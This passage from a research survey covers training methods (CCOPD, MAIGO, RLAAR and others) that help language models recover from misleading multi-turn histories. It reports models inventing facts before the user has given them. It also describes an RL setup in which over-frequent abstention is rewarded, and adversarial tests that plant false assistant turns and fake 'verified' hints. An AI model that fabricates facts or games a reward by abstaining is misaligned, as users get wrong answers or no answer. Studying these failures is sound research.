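The divergence *D* is the sum of the fourth column, 1.73, and nearly all of it comes from "600". A model calculates a score for each word and then turns the scores into probabilities. The gradient of *D* with respect to a word's score is *p*(*v*) × (log(*p*(*v*)/*q*(*v*)) − *D*). For "600" this is 0.60 × (3.40 − 1.73), or 1.00, so training lowers its score. For "3,000" it is 0.30 × (−1.10 − 1.73), or −0.85, so training raises it. An update with a step size of 0.5 makes "3,000" the most likely word and reduces the divergence to 0.91. It also raises "2,400" slightly, which later updates would reverse. In a real model all the scores depend on shared weights, so they would not change this neatly.

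The student gets this correction even if every answer it writes is wrong. It receives little penalty for the steps that led to 3,000 dollars, because the teacher also assigns them high probability.

A small divergence between the student and the teacher only loosely limits the difference in their accuracy. The sum of the token divergences, averaged over the student's answers, equals the divergence ε between the two models' distributions over whole answers. By Pinsker's inequality, their chances of reaching the right number then differ by at most √(ε/2). If ε is 0.02, they differ by at most 10 percentage points. But CCOPD minimises the average divergence per token, not the sum. In 200-token answers, an average of 0.001 adds up to 0.2, which raises the bound to 32 points.

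### Why only the final answer is trained

The loss covers only the reply to the user's last message, because before that the student's input lacks facts that the teacher's contains. After John's first message, for example, the teacher's input already includes the price of therapy, 125 dollars an hour, but the student's doesn't. Matching the teacher at that point would reward the student for guessing a price. Once the user has supplied every fact, any difference between the two models must come from how the conversation presents the facts or from the model's own earlier replies, which stay in the student's input. The training is meant to correct these differences.

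Lin and colleagues enforce this when they build the data. They drop any conversation in which the simulated user left out a piece of the problem, and they remove the model's last reply so that the history ends with the user. No text from the teacher enters the student's input or serves as a target.

Training a model to treat a misleading input like the clean one predates CCOPD. In *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025), the model first answers clean prompts, and those answers become fixed targets for the same prompts with a misleading cue added. *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation* (2026) gives the teacher the clean prompt and the student the biased one. The closest predecessor, *On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models* (2026), trains information from a prompt into a model's weights using reverse KL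 on the student's own text. In CCOPD, the student's input is a whole conversation, including the model's own premature guesses.

### Results on mathematics

The main run used 6,000 sharded conversations from GSM8K and an augmented version of it, with Qwen3-8B playing both the user and the assistant. It took 3,000 updates and about 132 hours of computing on consumer graphics cards. The first five rows below compare CCOPD with the starting model and three other methods. The last three show results for CCOPD with one part changed.

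| Qwen3-8B, accuracy on mathematics (percent) | Full prompt | Concatenated prompt | Sharded conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 90.3 | 87.4 | 65.9 |
| SFT | 93.2 | 91.3 | 65.9 |
| Distillation from a teacher with the solution | 86.0 | 85.0 | 56.3 |
| GRPO | 91.3 | 90.3 | 74.8 |
| CCOPD | 90.3 | 88.4 | 82.5 |
| CCOPD with forward KL | 93.2 | 91.3 | 79.0 |
| CCOPD with a 4B teacher | 90.3 | 88.4 | 68.0 |
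| CCOPD with a 14B teacher | 92.2 | 86.4 | 69.9 |

CCOPD closed about two thirds of the gap between sharded conversations and full prompts. Full-prompt accuracy did not change, so the model probably didn't just get better at word problems. A second run supports this. Lin and colleagues trained on 1,000 conversations from HotpotQA, a set of questions that each need several facts from Wikipedia. The training data contained no mathematics, but accuracy on sharded mathematics problems still rose to 76.7 percent.

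In the third row, a teacher also scores the student's own answers token by token, but it has the reference solution in its input, and the student got worse. Such a teacher may favour the solution's wording or skip steps that the student still needs. With the full prompt, the teacher gets only information that the user has also given the student.

The gain depended heavily on the model. Llama-3.1-8B rose from 46.6 to 53.4 percent, but Qwen3-4B rose only from 55.3 to 56.9 percent, even though it had a good teacher, solving 89.3 percent of the problems from the full prompt. Qwen3-4B gained far more on tasks outside mathematics, which makes its small gain here harder to explain. On AIME 2025, a much harder competition, CCOPD raised Qwen3-8B's sharded score from 3.3 to 10.0 percent, or from one problem in 30 to three.

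The smaller differences in the table need some care. Lin and colleagues describe their scores as averages over ten runs, but most of them match a whole number of problems out of 103, which is expected from a single run and unusual for an average of ten. They also list only one training seed. In *SMOPD*, Jiang and Huang (2026) trained Qwen3-1.7B twice with identical settings, using a similar form of self-distillation, and the two sharded scores differed by 2.5 points. CCOPD's 16.6-point gain is well beyond that. Its eight-problem lead over GRPO is probably real but less certain.

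### Forward KL and larger teachers

With forward KL, the sharded score was 79.0 percent, 3.5 points below the main version. Lin and colleagues argue that forward KL pushes the student to cover everything the teacher might write, while reverse KL penalises what the student tends to write after a bad conversation. In the three-word example, both versions lower the score of "600", but the gradient is 1.00 with reverse KL and 0.58 with forward KL, so their argument is right about the direction of the difference. But identical runs can differ so much that a 3.5-point gap between single runs isn't enough to show which version is better. Most of the improvement seems to come from comparing the two models token by token on the student's own answer, which both versions do.

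The choice of teacher mattered much more. Qwen3-14B solves 96.1 percent of these problems from the full prompt, compared with 90.3 percent for Qwen3-8B. But the student reached only 69.9 percent in sharded conversations when Qwen3-14B was its teacher, and it did about as badly with the smaller Qwen3-4B. If the teacher's ability were the bottleneck, the 14B teacher should have produced the best student by a wide margin.

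This is probably because a different model disagrees with the student even when both read the same prompt. They might choose different words, such as "total cost" and "overall", or set out the calculation in a different order. The loss counts all of these differences, so some of the training goes toward removing them. When the teacher is a frozen copy of the student, the two start out identical, so every disagreement comes from their different inputs. Training then has little to correct after a harmless conversation, and after the therapy conversation the largest disagreement should be in the part of the answer about the insurance.

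Research on ordinary distillation fits this account. Li, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter student with two teachers that scored similarly on mathematics. A teacher of the student's size, made from the same model by further reinforcement learning, closed more than 80 percent of the gap between student and teacher. A 7-billion-parameter teacher with slightly better scores produced no improvement. The overlap between the student's and teacher's most likely next tokens rose from about 72 to 91 percent in the successful run but stagnated in the failed one. *Demystifying On-Policy Distillation* (2026) also found that the best-performing of four teachers was the least effective.

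Li, Zuo and colleagues add that a teacher must offer something the student hasn't already learned. In CCOPD, the teacher is a frozen copy of the student, but its cleaner input is enough to make its probabilities worth copying. A larger teacher offers little more, because the student already solves nine in ten of the problems when the prompt is clean.

Lin and colleagues suggest a mismatch between models as a partial explanation, but this is still an inference. Measuring how much the 4B and 14B teachers disagree with the student on the same clean prompt would test it directly. The mismatch also can't be equally harmful everywhere, because outside mathematics both teachers came within about two points of the frozen copy.

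### Planting a wrong answer

Sharded conversations mix several difficulties, since the model receives the facts gradually and its mistakes differ from run to run. Lin and colleagues therefore built a more direct test of resistance to a bad turn. They give the model one of 103 mathematics problems in full, then plant a wrong answer, usually the correct number plus one. For the therapy problem, the planted answer would be 3,001 dollars.

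In the first version, the wrong answer is in the assistant's own turn, which follows the problem and begins "I have already solved the full problem". It gives 3,001 as the result of a checked calculation, then repeats the number in GSM8K's final-answer format. The user then asks for the final answer to the original problem "now".

In the second version, the user's message ends with an "important hint from a previous verified calculation", and there is no assistant message. The hint gives the wrong number, with an instruction to use it as the target if it is at all consistent with the problem. Both models received the same text in each version and answered each problem ten times.

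| Accuracy (percent) | Untrained | After CCOPD |
|---|---|---|
| Full prompt, nothing planted | 90.3 | 90.3 |
| Wrong answer from the assistant | 33.0 | 89.3 |
| Wrong hint from the user | 63.1 | 88.3 |

With the false assistant message in the history, the untrained model lost well over half of its correct answers, while the trained model got about one more problem in a hundred wrong. All the training conversations instead revealed the problem in pieces, and any wrong statement in them was one that Qwen3-8B had made by itself. The trained model's resistance therefore extended to a new kind of misleading history, and to false statements from the user as well as the assistant.

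The table doesn't show that models trust the assistant's words more than the user's. The planted messages differ in wording and position, and the user's hint allows the model to reject it, as Lin and colleagues point out. Part of the untrained model's collapse may also come from the request for an answer "now", which encourages it to repeat the last number without calculating. CCOPD trains the model to end a conversation with the full calculation it would give for a fresh problem, and a model that redoes the calculation will usually notice that 3,001 is wrong. Asking both models to show their work would separate the effect of this habit from that of resistance to the false claim. A planted number without reasoning is also easier to reject than the invented insurance, which is a plausible assumption about John.

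Much larger models also fail this kind of test. In *Pigeonholing*, the accuracy of GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on spatial reasoning problems fell by an average of 37 percent after wrong answers in the assistant's earlier turns, and by 39 percent after a wrong suggestion from the user. The researchers also trained three small models on multiple-choice questions with wrong answers planted in the conversation. When tested after three planted wrong answers on questions about what other people believe and want, Qwen2.5-3B scored 69.0 percent if its reinforcement learning had included planted errors and 48.5 percent if it had not. Adding planted errors to DPO training raised the score from 44.0 to 55.5 percent, so preference training can also teach some resistance to a bad history.

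But those models did not reliably get better at improving their own wrong answers over several attempts. A planted error can appear in a problem the model finds easy, while its own errors are mostly in problems it finds hard. A high score on a planted-answer test therefore shows that the model keeps its normal ability when someone misleads it, but is little evidence of whether it can fix a mistake it made because it didn't know better. CCOPD's sharded result is separate evidence on this point because the model made the mistakes in those conversations itself, though on problems it can mostly solve.

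### What prompting can do instead

Lin and colleagues also tried to get the same benefit from the untrained model with instructions or edits to the transcript. In "reset then answer", the model restates the current goal in one sentence before every reply, but the full history stays in place despite the name. In "defer until complete", the model checks before every reply whether it has all the necessary facts, and holds back its answer if not. In a third test, a second model rewrote the finished conversation as a single request. In a fourth, they replaced each earlier reply with a neutral acknowledgement of the same length.

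| Sharded mathematics, Qwen3-8B | Accuracy (percent) |
|---|---|
| Untrained, no help | 65.9 |
| Defer until complete | 67.0 |
| Rewritten request from Qwen3-4B | 68.0 |
| Reset then answer | 72.8 |
| Rewritten request from Qwen3-8B | 79.6 |
| Earlier replies neutralised | 80.6 |
| CCOPD, no help | 82.5 |
| CCOPD with reset then answer | 79.6 |
| CCOPD with defer until complete | 77.7 |

The instruction to restate the goal closed a little over a quarter of the gap to the full prompt, a worthwhile gain from one sentence of text. The instruction to wait had almost no effect. It relies on the model to judge whether it has all the facts, and a model that invents an insurance policy may also wrongly conclude that it does.

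Neutralising the replies scored within two problems of CCOPD, so on this benchmark training gains about as much as discarding what the model wrote. But training keeps the replies available, and in one test by Lin and colleagues the trained model could still use a number that appeared only in an earlier reply. Training also avoids the need for a second model or extra text at every turn.

Both instructions lowered the trained model's score, by 2.9 and 4.8 points, possibly because they make the model write more about the task, and a wrong summary of the goal adds another misleading sentence to the history.

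*Reset Is Not Recovery* (Shnaidman, 2026) found a sharper divide between instructions and deletion. A simulated user repeatedly insists on a wrong option in a multiple-choice question, then withdraws the claim or tells the model to ignore it. Shnaidman tested seven open models on two sets of questions, making 14 combinations, and counted a model as recovered only if its average accuracy returned to within one point of its clean score. Retractions, stronger system messages and requests to verify the answer each met this standard in only two or three combinations. A neutral summary of the conversation met it in 11, and deleting the pressure met it in all 14. An instruction could help quite a lot and still fall short of the standard, but asking a model to disregard something is clearly a poor substitute for removing it, and training is meant to close that gap.

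### Where the clean prompt runs out

Like RLSTA, CCOPD depends on what the starting model can do with a single prompt, and it has no verifier to catch the teacher's mistakes. It also needs a full prompt, which Lin and colleagues already have because they start with complete problems and split them. In a real chat, where the user changes their mind or asks about something the model wrote, someone would first have to work out a clean version of the request. Lin and colleagues suggest that people could write and check such versions for conversations that went wrong.

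The experiments also don't include user corrections. Every number the user gives in the training conversations is correct, and the mathematics results don't show what the trained model would do if the user first gave a price of 90 dollars and later changed it to 125. The planted hint shows only that the model can reject a false number when the true facts are in the same message.

All the Qwen3 results also come from runs with long reasoning switched off. Longer answers could weaken the method, because the teacher has to score text that drifts further from anything it would have written. Li, Zuo and colleagues measured this in ordinary distillation by letting a teacher take over a student's solution partway through. Accuracy rose by 37 percentage points when the teacher took over after 1,000 tokens, but by only 2 points when it took over after 16,000.

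Finally, training only the last reply does not correct the earlier replies that cause the problem. The model may still assume an insurance policy in its second message, and a user who stops reading there gets the wrong idea about the bill. CCOPD does not teach the model to ask about insurance or to wait for the price before calculating.

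## Cleaning the earlier turns as well as the last

RLSTA and CCOPD train only the final answer. Three other methods also train the model's earlier replies, so that fewer mistakes enter the history. MAIGO trains each reply towards what the model would write without its own previous replies in context. Found in Conversation and RLAAR train the model to wait until the user has given all the facts before answering.

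### Scoring each reply without the earlier ones

In MAIGO, the current model writes every reply in each training conversation. As in CCOPD, a second copy of the model then scores these replies token by token from a cleaner input, but Zheng and colleagues update this copy instead of freezing it. Its weights are a running average that moves 1 percent of the way towards the current model's weights after each training update. After a full run of 100 updates, the starting weights still make up about 37 percent of the average.

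The scoring copy's input depends on the reply:

- *Middle replies*, which come before the user's last message: the user's messages so far, without any of the model's earlier replies.
- *Final answers:* all the user's messages, followed by the full task in a standard format, again without the model's replies.
- *Answers to full prompts*, which make up about a fifth of the training steps: the same full prompt that the model in training receives.

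Suppose the model's second reply to the physical therapy question includes a sentence about insurance. The model's input for the third reply contains that sentence, but the scoring copy's input doesn't. If part of the third reply builds on the sentence, the scoring copy gives that part a low probability, and training discourages it. The scoring copy doesn't get the full task at this point because that would reward guessing. Lin and colleagues trained only the final answer to avoid the same problem.

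Deleting earlier replies can't prevent the first mistake, though. There is nothing to delete before the first reply, so both copies have the same input and differ only because one lags behind the other. If the model tends to assume insurance whenever it sees those user messages, the scoring copy does too. MAIGO should therefore be better at stopping an assumption from spreading than at stopping the model from making it.

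One of the published conversations fits this. The user asks for a company's net profit margin and gives only its net income, 20,000 dollars. The trained model immediately writes a function call with a made-up revenue of 500,000 dollars, then replaces that number when the user gives the real one. Later it also invents figures for the company's debts and assets and replaces them when the user gives the real ones. Its final function calls are correct, while the untrained model fails the task.

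Zheng and colleagues include the full-prompt steps to protect the model's ability to answer single prompts. Both copies have the same input in these steps, so comparing them adds no new information about the task and only keeps the model close to its recent average.

### How much to trust each comparison

MAIGO gives less weight to middle replies that the scoring copy finds very unlikely, since its probabilities may be a poor guide to such unusual text. For middle reply *t*, the discrepancy δₜ is the average absolute difference between the log-probabilities that the two copies give to each token of the reply. The weight is

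*w*ₜ = *M*ₜ / (*M*ₜ + δₜ),

where *M*ₜ is the median discrepancy among the middle replies up to and including *t*. A reply at the median gets a weight of one half. If the four middle replies in the therapy conversation had discrepancies of 0.01, 0.20, 0.10 and 0.80, their weights would be 0.50, 0.34, 0.50 and 0.16.

The last reply gets little weight here, but its discrepancy could be large because it relies on the invented insurance. The formula doesn't separate replies that need correcting from replies that are too strange to learn from.

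The loss for middle replies is the Jensen–Shannon divergence,

*D*ⱼₛ(*p*, *q*) = ½ *D*(*p* ‖ *m*) + ½ *D*(*q* ‖ *m*), with *m* = ½(*p* + *q*),

where *p* and *q* are the two copies' probabilities for the next token and *D* is the KL divergence. It can't exceed log 2, or about 0.69, whereas the reverse KL divergence that MAIGO uses for final answers has no upper limit. Zheng and colleagues also cap each token's loss at 0.5, so a few extreme tokens can't dominate an update. To save computing time, they train on only one randomly chosen middle reply per conversation.

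### What the middle replies contribute

The table shows results for Qwen2.5-7B, averaged over four training runs. The last four rows each change one part of MAIGO.

| Accuracy (percent) | Sharded mathematics | Sharded function calls | Sharded database queries | Sharded code | Sharded average | Full-prompt average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 70.5 | 17.8 | 42.2 | 80.6 | 52.8 | 79.3 |
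| MAIGO | 82.5 | 46.8 | 50.0 | 85.2 | 66.1 | 78.6 |
| No training on middle replies | 76.1 | 41.5 | 47.8 | 81.0 | 61.6 | 79.2 |
| Same weight for all middle replies | 81.7 | 44.6 | 45.6 | 79.3 | 62.8 | 79.3 |
| Final answers scored from the full task alone | 82.0 | 48.1 | 49.1 | 84.6 | 65.9 | 77.6 |
| No full-prompt steps | 78.7 | 48.0 | 47.4 | 81.1 | 63.8 | 77.8 |

MAIGO closed half of the gap between the sharded and full-prompt averages, and it beat RLSTA's 57.6 percent in the same experiment. Function calls improved most but remained far below their full-prompt score of 82.2 percent. In one failure, the user wants stock prices for Apple over one week, Microsoft over two, Amazon over three and Tesla over a month. The trained model applies each of the four periods to the whole list of companies.

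Leaving out the middle replies lowered the sharded average by 4.5 points, the largest drop. But the model still scored 8.8 points higher than before training, so training on only final answers and full prompts keeps about two thirds of MAIGO's gain. Learning to answer after imperfect middle replies therefore seems to matter more than making those replies cleaner.

The 3.4-point loss from using the same weight for every middle reply is harder to interpret. Zheng and colleagues appear to have set that weight to 1, while the formula's weights averaged 0.43 to 0.52 across the four tasks, so the change also roughly doubled the influence of the middle replies. A constant weight of 0.5 would have been a better control.

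Removing the full-prompt steps lowered the full-prompt average by only 0.8 points but the sharded average by 2.3. These steps seem to stabilize training in general more than they protect single-prompt ability.

The sharded average also rose for other models, from 43.5 to 58.2 percent for Qwen2.5-3B and from 50.7 to 66.1 percent for Llama-3.1-8B. Full-prompt scores rose slightly for both. Zheng and colleagues trained a separate version of the model for each kind of task, but a single version trained on all four did at least as well, with a sharded average of 68.3 percent. That version trained on a larger batch at each update, so the comparison isn't exact.

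Jiang and Huang tried two changes to a similar method. The first ignored the 20 percent of tokens in each middle reply that the model was most certain about, and it raised sharded mathematics scores by 1.0 to 2.5 points in three Qwen3 models. Most of these comparisons use single runs, which can differ by that much anyway, but repeated runs with the 4-billion-parameter model gave an average gain of 1.7 points. The second change gave middle replies more weight when the final answer was wrong, on the theory that failed conversations contain more mistakes to correct. It lowered the smallest model's score by 4.0 points. A wrong final answer may be too crude a signal for training individual replies, because it doesn't show which earlier reply, if any, was at fault.

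### Teaching a model to wait before it answers

Found in Conversation also tries to prevent the first mistake. Chen, Wu and Leskovec begin with SFT on sharded mathematics conversations in which every reply before the last either says it is too early to answer or asks for a missing fact. For example, the model might respond to John's first message by saying it needs more details, and later ask for the hourly price.

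GPT-4o-mini writes these replies in varied wording so that the model being trained doesn't just memorise a phrase. A specific question appears only late in a conversation, and only if a judge confirms that the fact it asks for is missing and necessary. Nearly all the final answers are correct solutions that the trained model itself wrote from the concatenated prompt.

After SFT, the model tends to withhold answers too often, so a self-distillation stage trains it to answer once it has the facts. The model writes new middle replies, which stay in its input, but it is not trained on them directly. A frozen copy of the original model then writes an answer from the concatenated prompt. Training reduces the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two models' probabilities along this answer.

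| Accuracy on mathematics (percent) | Concatenated, untrained | Concatenated, trained | Sharded, untrained | Sharded, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 60.2 | 52.6 | 39.2 | 60.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 71.5 | 72.3 | 44.7 | 71.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 85.0 | 82.6 | 58.9 | 78.7 |
| OLMo-2-13B | 82.2 | 77.8 | 54.4 | 77.1 |
| Phi-4 (14B) | 89.4 | 88.0 | 61.2 | 82.4 |

In sharded conversations, the trained models reached 92 to 100 percent of their original concatenated scores. Four of the five also wrote 17 to 33 percent less text per conversation, because they made short requests for information instead of writing long premature solutions.

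Part of the gain comes from answering more often. Before training, Llama-3.1-8B gave no answer in 22.2 percent of conversations even after the user had supplied every fact, and training cut this to 3.3 percent. If the missing answers had been right as often as the others, this change would account for about 11 points of the model's 27-point gain, and more accurate answers would account for the rest.

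The smallest model got worse at single prompts, losing 7.6 points on the concatenated prompt and 4.2 on the full prompt. Chen, Wu and Leskovec suggest that a 3-billion-parameter model has too little capacity to learn the new behaviour without losing some of the old. That may be right, but OLMo-2-13B also lost 4.4 points on the concatenated prompt, and the method has nothing like MAIGO's full-prompt steps. The confidence intervals before and after training overlap for both models, so the true losses could be much smaller or larger.

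### Why the model's own replies work better

Chen, Wu and Leskovec measured the contribution of each stage on Llama-3.1-8B:

| Training | Sharded mathematics (percent) |
|---|---|
| None | 44.7 |
| SFT only | 55.6 |
| SFT, then distillation with fixed middle replies | 60.0 |
| SFT, then distillation with the model's own middle replies | 71.7 |

Learning to wait raised accuracy by 10.9 points. Distillation then added only 4.4 points with fixed replies, but 16.1 points when the model wrote its own.

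The fixed replies all withhold an answer properly. The model's own replies probably do so less cleanly, and may include a partial calculation or a guess. A model trained only on the fixed replies gets no practice at answering after its own slips, which it has to do in the test. Kumar and colleagues found a similar mismatch when they trained a model to correct itself.

However, this comparison changes two things, because the model's own replies are both newly written and more likely to contain mistakes. The stored conversations that Chen and colleagues used for RLSTA worked well, but they were full of premature guesses. Researchers could separate the two explanations by storing the conversations that Llama writes just after SFT and reusing them throughout distillation. If the resulting model scored close to 71.7 percent, realistic replies would matter more than new ones, and developers could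 avoid generating whole conversations during training.

The result doesn't depend on GPT-4o-mini's wording. When Llama-3.1-8B wrote the waiting replies for its own SFT data, the final score was 70.1 percent.

### Rewarding a model for abstaining

RLAAR uses reinforcement learning to teach a model when to wait. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Lost in Multi-turn Conversation via Curriculum RL*, have the current model write every reply in a sharded conversation and then score only the last one:

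- If the user has revealed the whole task, the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise.
- If the conversation stops while facts are still missing, the reward is 1 if the last reply contains the word "Abstain" and 0 otherwise.

By default, about one conversation in ten stops early. The model can't distinguish these from the beginnings of complete conversations, so learning to abstain at the end of a truncated conversation should also teach it to abstain partway through a complete one.

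The share of truncated conversations greatly affects the results. These are for Qwen3-1.7B, averaged over mathematics, code, database queries and function calls. The middle column gives sharded accuracy as a percentage of concatenated accuracy, and the last column shows how often the model abstained when facts were missing.

| Truncated conversations | Relative sharded accuracy | Abstained when it should |
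|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 58.8 | 23.0 |
| None | 64.3 | 17.4 |
| 10 percent | 71.9 | 68.4 |
| 20 percent | 70.8 | 69.5 |
| 30 percent | 62.6 | 72.8 |
| 40 percent | 47.1 | 80.3 |
| 50 percent | 27.4 | 92.8 |

When training included no truncated conversations, the model abstained less often than it had before training, because it could earn a reward only by answering. When training included too many, it abstained even when it had all the facts. A model that always abstains earns an average reward of 0.5 if half of the conversations are truncated, but only 0.1 at the default setting.

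Training also follows a curriculum, since a model that starts with long conversations rarely earns a reward. The model first trains on full prompts, and its average reward over five training steps sets a baseline. The researchers then split each task into two pieces and add another piece, up to five in total, whenever the recent average reward reaches 80 percent of the baseline. The last 100 steps use a random number of pieces.

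Qwen3-1.7B's relative sharded accuracy was 71.9 percent with the curriculum and 63.2 percent without it. Moving on too early was worse than having no curriculum. Lowering the threshold from the default 80 percent to 60 percent reduced relative accuracy to 40.9 percent, well below that of the untrained model. Raising it to 100 percent gave a relative accuracy of 65.6 percent, and the model took more than 1,000 steps to reach the last stage, compared with 90 at the default.

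On mathematics, RLAAR raised sharded accuracy from 59.8 to 79.2 percent for Qwen2.5-7B and from 72.8 to 82.2 percent for Qwen3-8B, while both models' concatenated scores changed by little more than a point. In one problem, the user asks how many tomato vines Steve needs. A typical untrained model assumes he wants 10 plants, keeps guessing as the user adds facts, and gives a final answer of 10. The trained model abstains until the user has said how much Steve and his girlfriend eat and how much each vine produces, then correctly answers 21.

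In mathematics tests with Qwen2.5-7B, MAIGO closed about 65 percent of the gap to the full prompt, while Found in Conversation and RLAAR closed about 76 and 87 percent of the gap to the concatenated prompt. These percentages can't be fairly ranked because the evaluations used different test sets and simulated users, and MAIGO trained for only 100 updates.

### When there is nothing to wait for

When the user hasn't finished explaining, preventing a mistake is clearly better than correcting it later, because the user never sees a false claim and the model has nothing to undo. Telling a model to wait is a poor substitute for training. When Chen, Wu and Leskovec told untrained models not to assume or calculate anything until they had every value, sharded accuracy fell in three of the five models, including a drop from 44.7 to 31.3 percent in Llama-3.1-8B.

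Waiting doesn't guarantee a better final answer. Li, Chen and colleagues also fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on replies by Gemini 2.5 Pro. The model then abstained in 49.0 percent of the cases where it should have, up from 33.5 percent, but its relative sharded accuracy rose only from 62.6 to 62.7 percent. Removing the model's earlier replies from the history doesn't fully solve the problem either. In video experiments by Suresh and colleagues, deleting those replies recovered only part of the loss, and so did hiding them while keeping every other token in its original position.

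Prevention also helps little when the user supplies wrong facts. In the correction setting, the first message appears complete, so the model has no reason to abstain. Chen and colleagues use this case to argue that a model must learn to revise its answers, not just delay them.

The side test by Chen, Wu and Leskovec, in which the user corrects false values, is at most weak evidence against this. The trained Llama-3.1-8B scored 69.5 percent, compared with 71.0 percent on the same problems without false values, but they used only 20 problems and didn't test the untrained model. The task also still arrived in pieces, so waiting could help for much of the conversation.

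*You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) provides stronger evidence that a user's own words can mislead a model. In one task, a user who is buying four bags suggests buying two instead, then rejects the idea, so the correct total is still the total for four. Eight models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, averaged 91.7 percent accuracy when a single message stated each task directly. Adding a rejected change to that message, which contained no earlier model replies, lowered accuracy to 84.2 percent. In sharded conversations, a rejected change lowered accuracy from 55.4 to 47.4 percent, and an accepted one lowered it to 49.9 percent.

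Their remedy trains only the final answer, through self-distillation on the whole conversation. The teacher gets a clean statement of the task after the user's decision, with four bags if the user rejected the change and two if they accepted it. This raised accuracy by an average of 10.8 points across four models.

A model may also have to continue from an existing bad reply, either because the user switched models halfway through the conversation or because the model itself answered too soon, which even a model trained to wait sometimes does. Averaged over the four kinds of task, the RLAAR version of Qwen2.5-7B failed to abstain in about a third of the cases where facts were missing, and the RLAAR version of Qwen3-8B failed in about a quarter. RLAAR gives a model some practice at recovering from these early answers, because they stay in its training conversations and the reward depends on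 the final answer, but it gives no practice with a user who changes a fact.

Developers can combine the two approaches. Chen and colleagues added an instruction to abstain to their RLSTA-trained Qwen2.5-7B, which had learned to recover from bad histories but not to wait. This raised its average sharded score from 74.4 to 77.3 percent of its single-prompt score, slightly above RLAAR's 76.4 percent. The instruction helped most on database queries and code, and slightly lowered the score on mathematics, where the model had almost no loss left to recover.

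## Agents that copy or must repair their own past actions

An agent is a model that works towards a goal over many steps, for example by clicking through a website or running commands on a computer. Each step adds an action and its result to the transcript, so a bad step stays in the model's input for every later step. An agent often can't wait until it has all the facts, because it has to act to discover them. Its mistakes can also change things outside the transcript. Deleting an invented insurance policy from a chat removes the problem, but if an agent picks up a tomato instead of an egg, deleting that step leaves it still holding the tomato.

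Agents repair many of their own errors without further training. Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *When to Intervene?*, examined 1,259 runs by agents built on four models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5. The agents repaired 725 of 1,403 errors without help. They repaired 55 percent in tasks on a simulated desktop and 33 percent in a separate set of web tasks, all done by GPT-5. The study counted any way of removing the obstacle as a repair. *Lost in Recovery* (2026) more strictly requires the agent to restore a state from which the same actions would have the same results as if the error had not happened. It concludes that current agents lack both the tendency and the ability to recover on their own, and suggests training them on erroneous states paired with corrective actions.

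### Preferring the action from a short history

*Mitigating Conversational Inertia in Multi-Turn Agents*, by Wan, Cao and colleagues, presents Context Preference Learning, a method meant to stop agents from copying their earlier replies. The model chooses an action twice in the same state, once with the full history and once with only the last six rounds, where a round is one observation and one reply. The two actions form a preference pair, with the short-history action as the chosen answer and the full-history action as the rejected one.

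Suppose an agent has taken 30 steps in a maze, many of them in a loop of right, left, right, left. It moves right again when given the whole history, but up when given only the last six rounds. The researchers mark "up" as chosen and "right" as rejected in a preference pair without checking which is better, so they need no verifier or expert solutions. "Up" could lead to a dead end, but the method relies on short histories producing better actions on average. Before training, Qwen3-8B averaged 64.9 across the study's eight environments with the last six rounds and 54.4 with the full history.

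The program then carries out the rejected move, so the run continues along the path that the long history produced. Because that move also enters the next short history, the chosen actions are responses to inputs that already contain some of the looping.

Two filters remove pairs that would be of little use for training. The long history must be at least 20 steps longer than the short one, so that the two inputs differ substantially, and the two actions must be different.

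During training, the DPO loss uses only the short history as the input for both the chosen and rejected actions, even though the rejected action came from the long history. The chosen action, unlike the chosen answers in Chen and colleagues' DPO pairs, is the model's own response to that exact input. This avoids a possible cause of DPO's poor results on misleading conversations. However, the model gets no practice at acting well after a long history, so any improvement there has to carry over from short ones.

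### Training compared with clearing the history

Wan and colleagues collected 1,000 pairs from each of eight text environments: the maze, household chores (ALFWorld), online shopping (WebShop), crafting, a frozen lake with holes, Hangman, the number puzzle 2048 and the sliding-block puzzle Rush Hour. They trained for two epochs with LoRA, updating a number of parameters equal to about 0.4 percent of the model's total.

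They also tested a remedy that needs no training. The program lets the agent's history grow to 12 rounds, deletes all but the latest round, and then lets the history grow again. The table compares this periodic clearing with three other ways of handling the history. In the summary version, the same model summarizes the history before each clearing, and the agent keeps the summaries.

| Average score in eight environments | Qwen3-8B, untrained | Qwen3-8B, trained | Llama-3.1-8B, untrained | Llama-3.1-8B, trained |
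|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full history | 54.4 | 59.0 | 48.3 | 47.9 |
| Last six rounds | 64.9 | 67.4 | 58.6 | 58.7 |
| Summary at each clearing | 68.8 | 70.8 | 57.9 | 58.3 |
| Periodic clearing | 68.9 | 72.5 | 59.2 | 59.8 |

Clearing helped much more than training. It raised the untrained Qwen3-8B's score by 14.5 points, while training raised the full-history score by 4.6. Combining training with clearing added 3.6 points over clearing alone, several times the uncertainty in the averages. Llama-3.1-8B gained 10.9 points from clearing and almost nothing from training.

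The gains were also uneven across tasks. With the full history, almost half of the average improvement came from WebShop, where Qwen3-8B's score rose from 23.3 to 40.5. With clearing, WebShop and the maze together accounted for two thirds of the average improvement.

Wan and colleagues suggest that Llama gained less because it copies itself less. It repeated its last action in 6 percent of crafting steps, compared with 28 percent for Qwen3-8B. But both models scored about ten points lower with the full history than with only the last six rounds, so Llama also had something to gain. Its actions with a long history may be worse for reasons other than copying, or the training settings may have suited it less well.

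The training and test environments were the same, so the results don't show whether the habit carries over to a new kind of task. Training only 0.02 percent of the parameters still gave a score of 71.0 with clearing. This makes it less likely that the model simply learned eight separate strategies, but a test on an unseen environment is still needed. The pairs from Qwen3-8B also helped the smaller Qwen3-1.7B, raising its score with the last six rounds from 50.9 to 52.7. Scores on two general tests of knowledge and reasoning barely changed.

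A separate maze experiment shows why keeping only recent rounds may not be enough. Wan and colleagues started agents from the same position and planted four moves in their history, either a sensible approach (left, left, up, up) or a loop (right, left, right, left). With the loop planted, agents that always saw the last six rounds scored 3.1, while agents whose history was periodically cleared scored 32.8. The planted moves soon dropped out of the six-round history, but by then the agents had continued the pattern with their own moves. Clearing the history down to a single round leaves much less of a pattern to copy.

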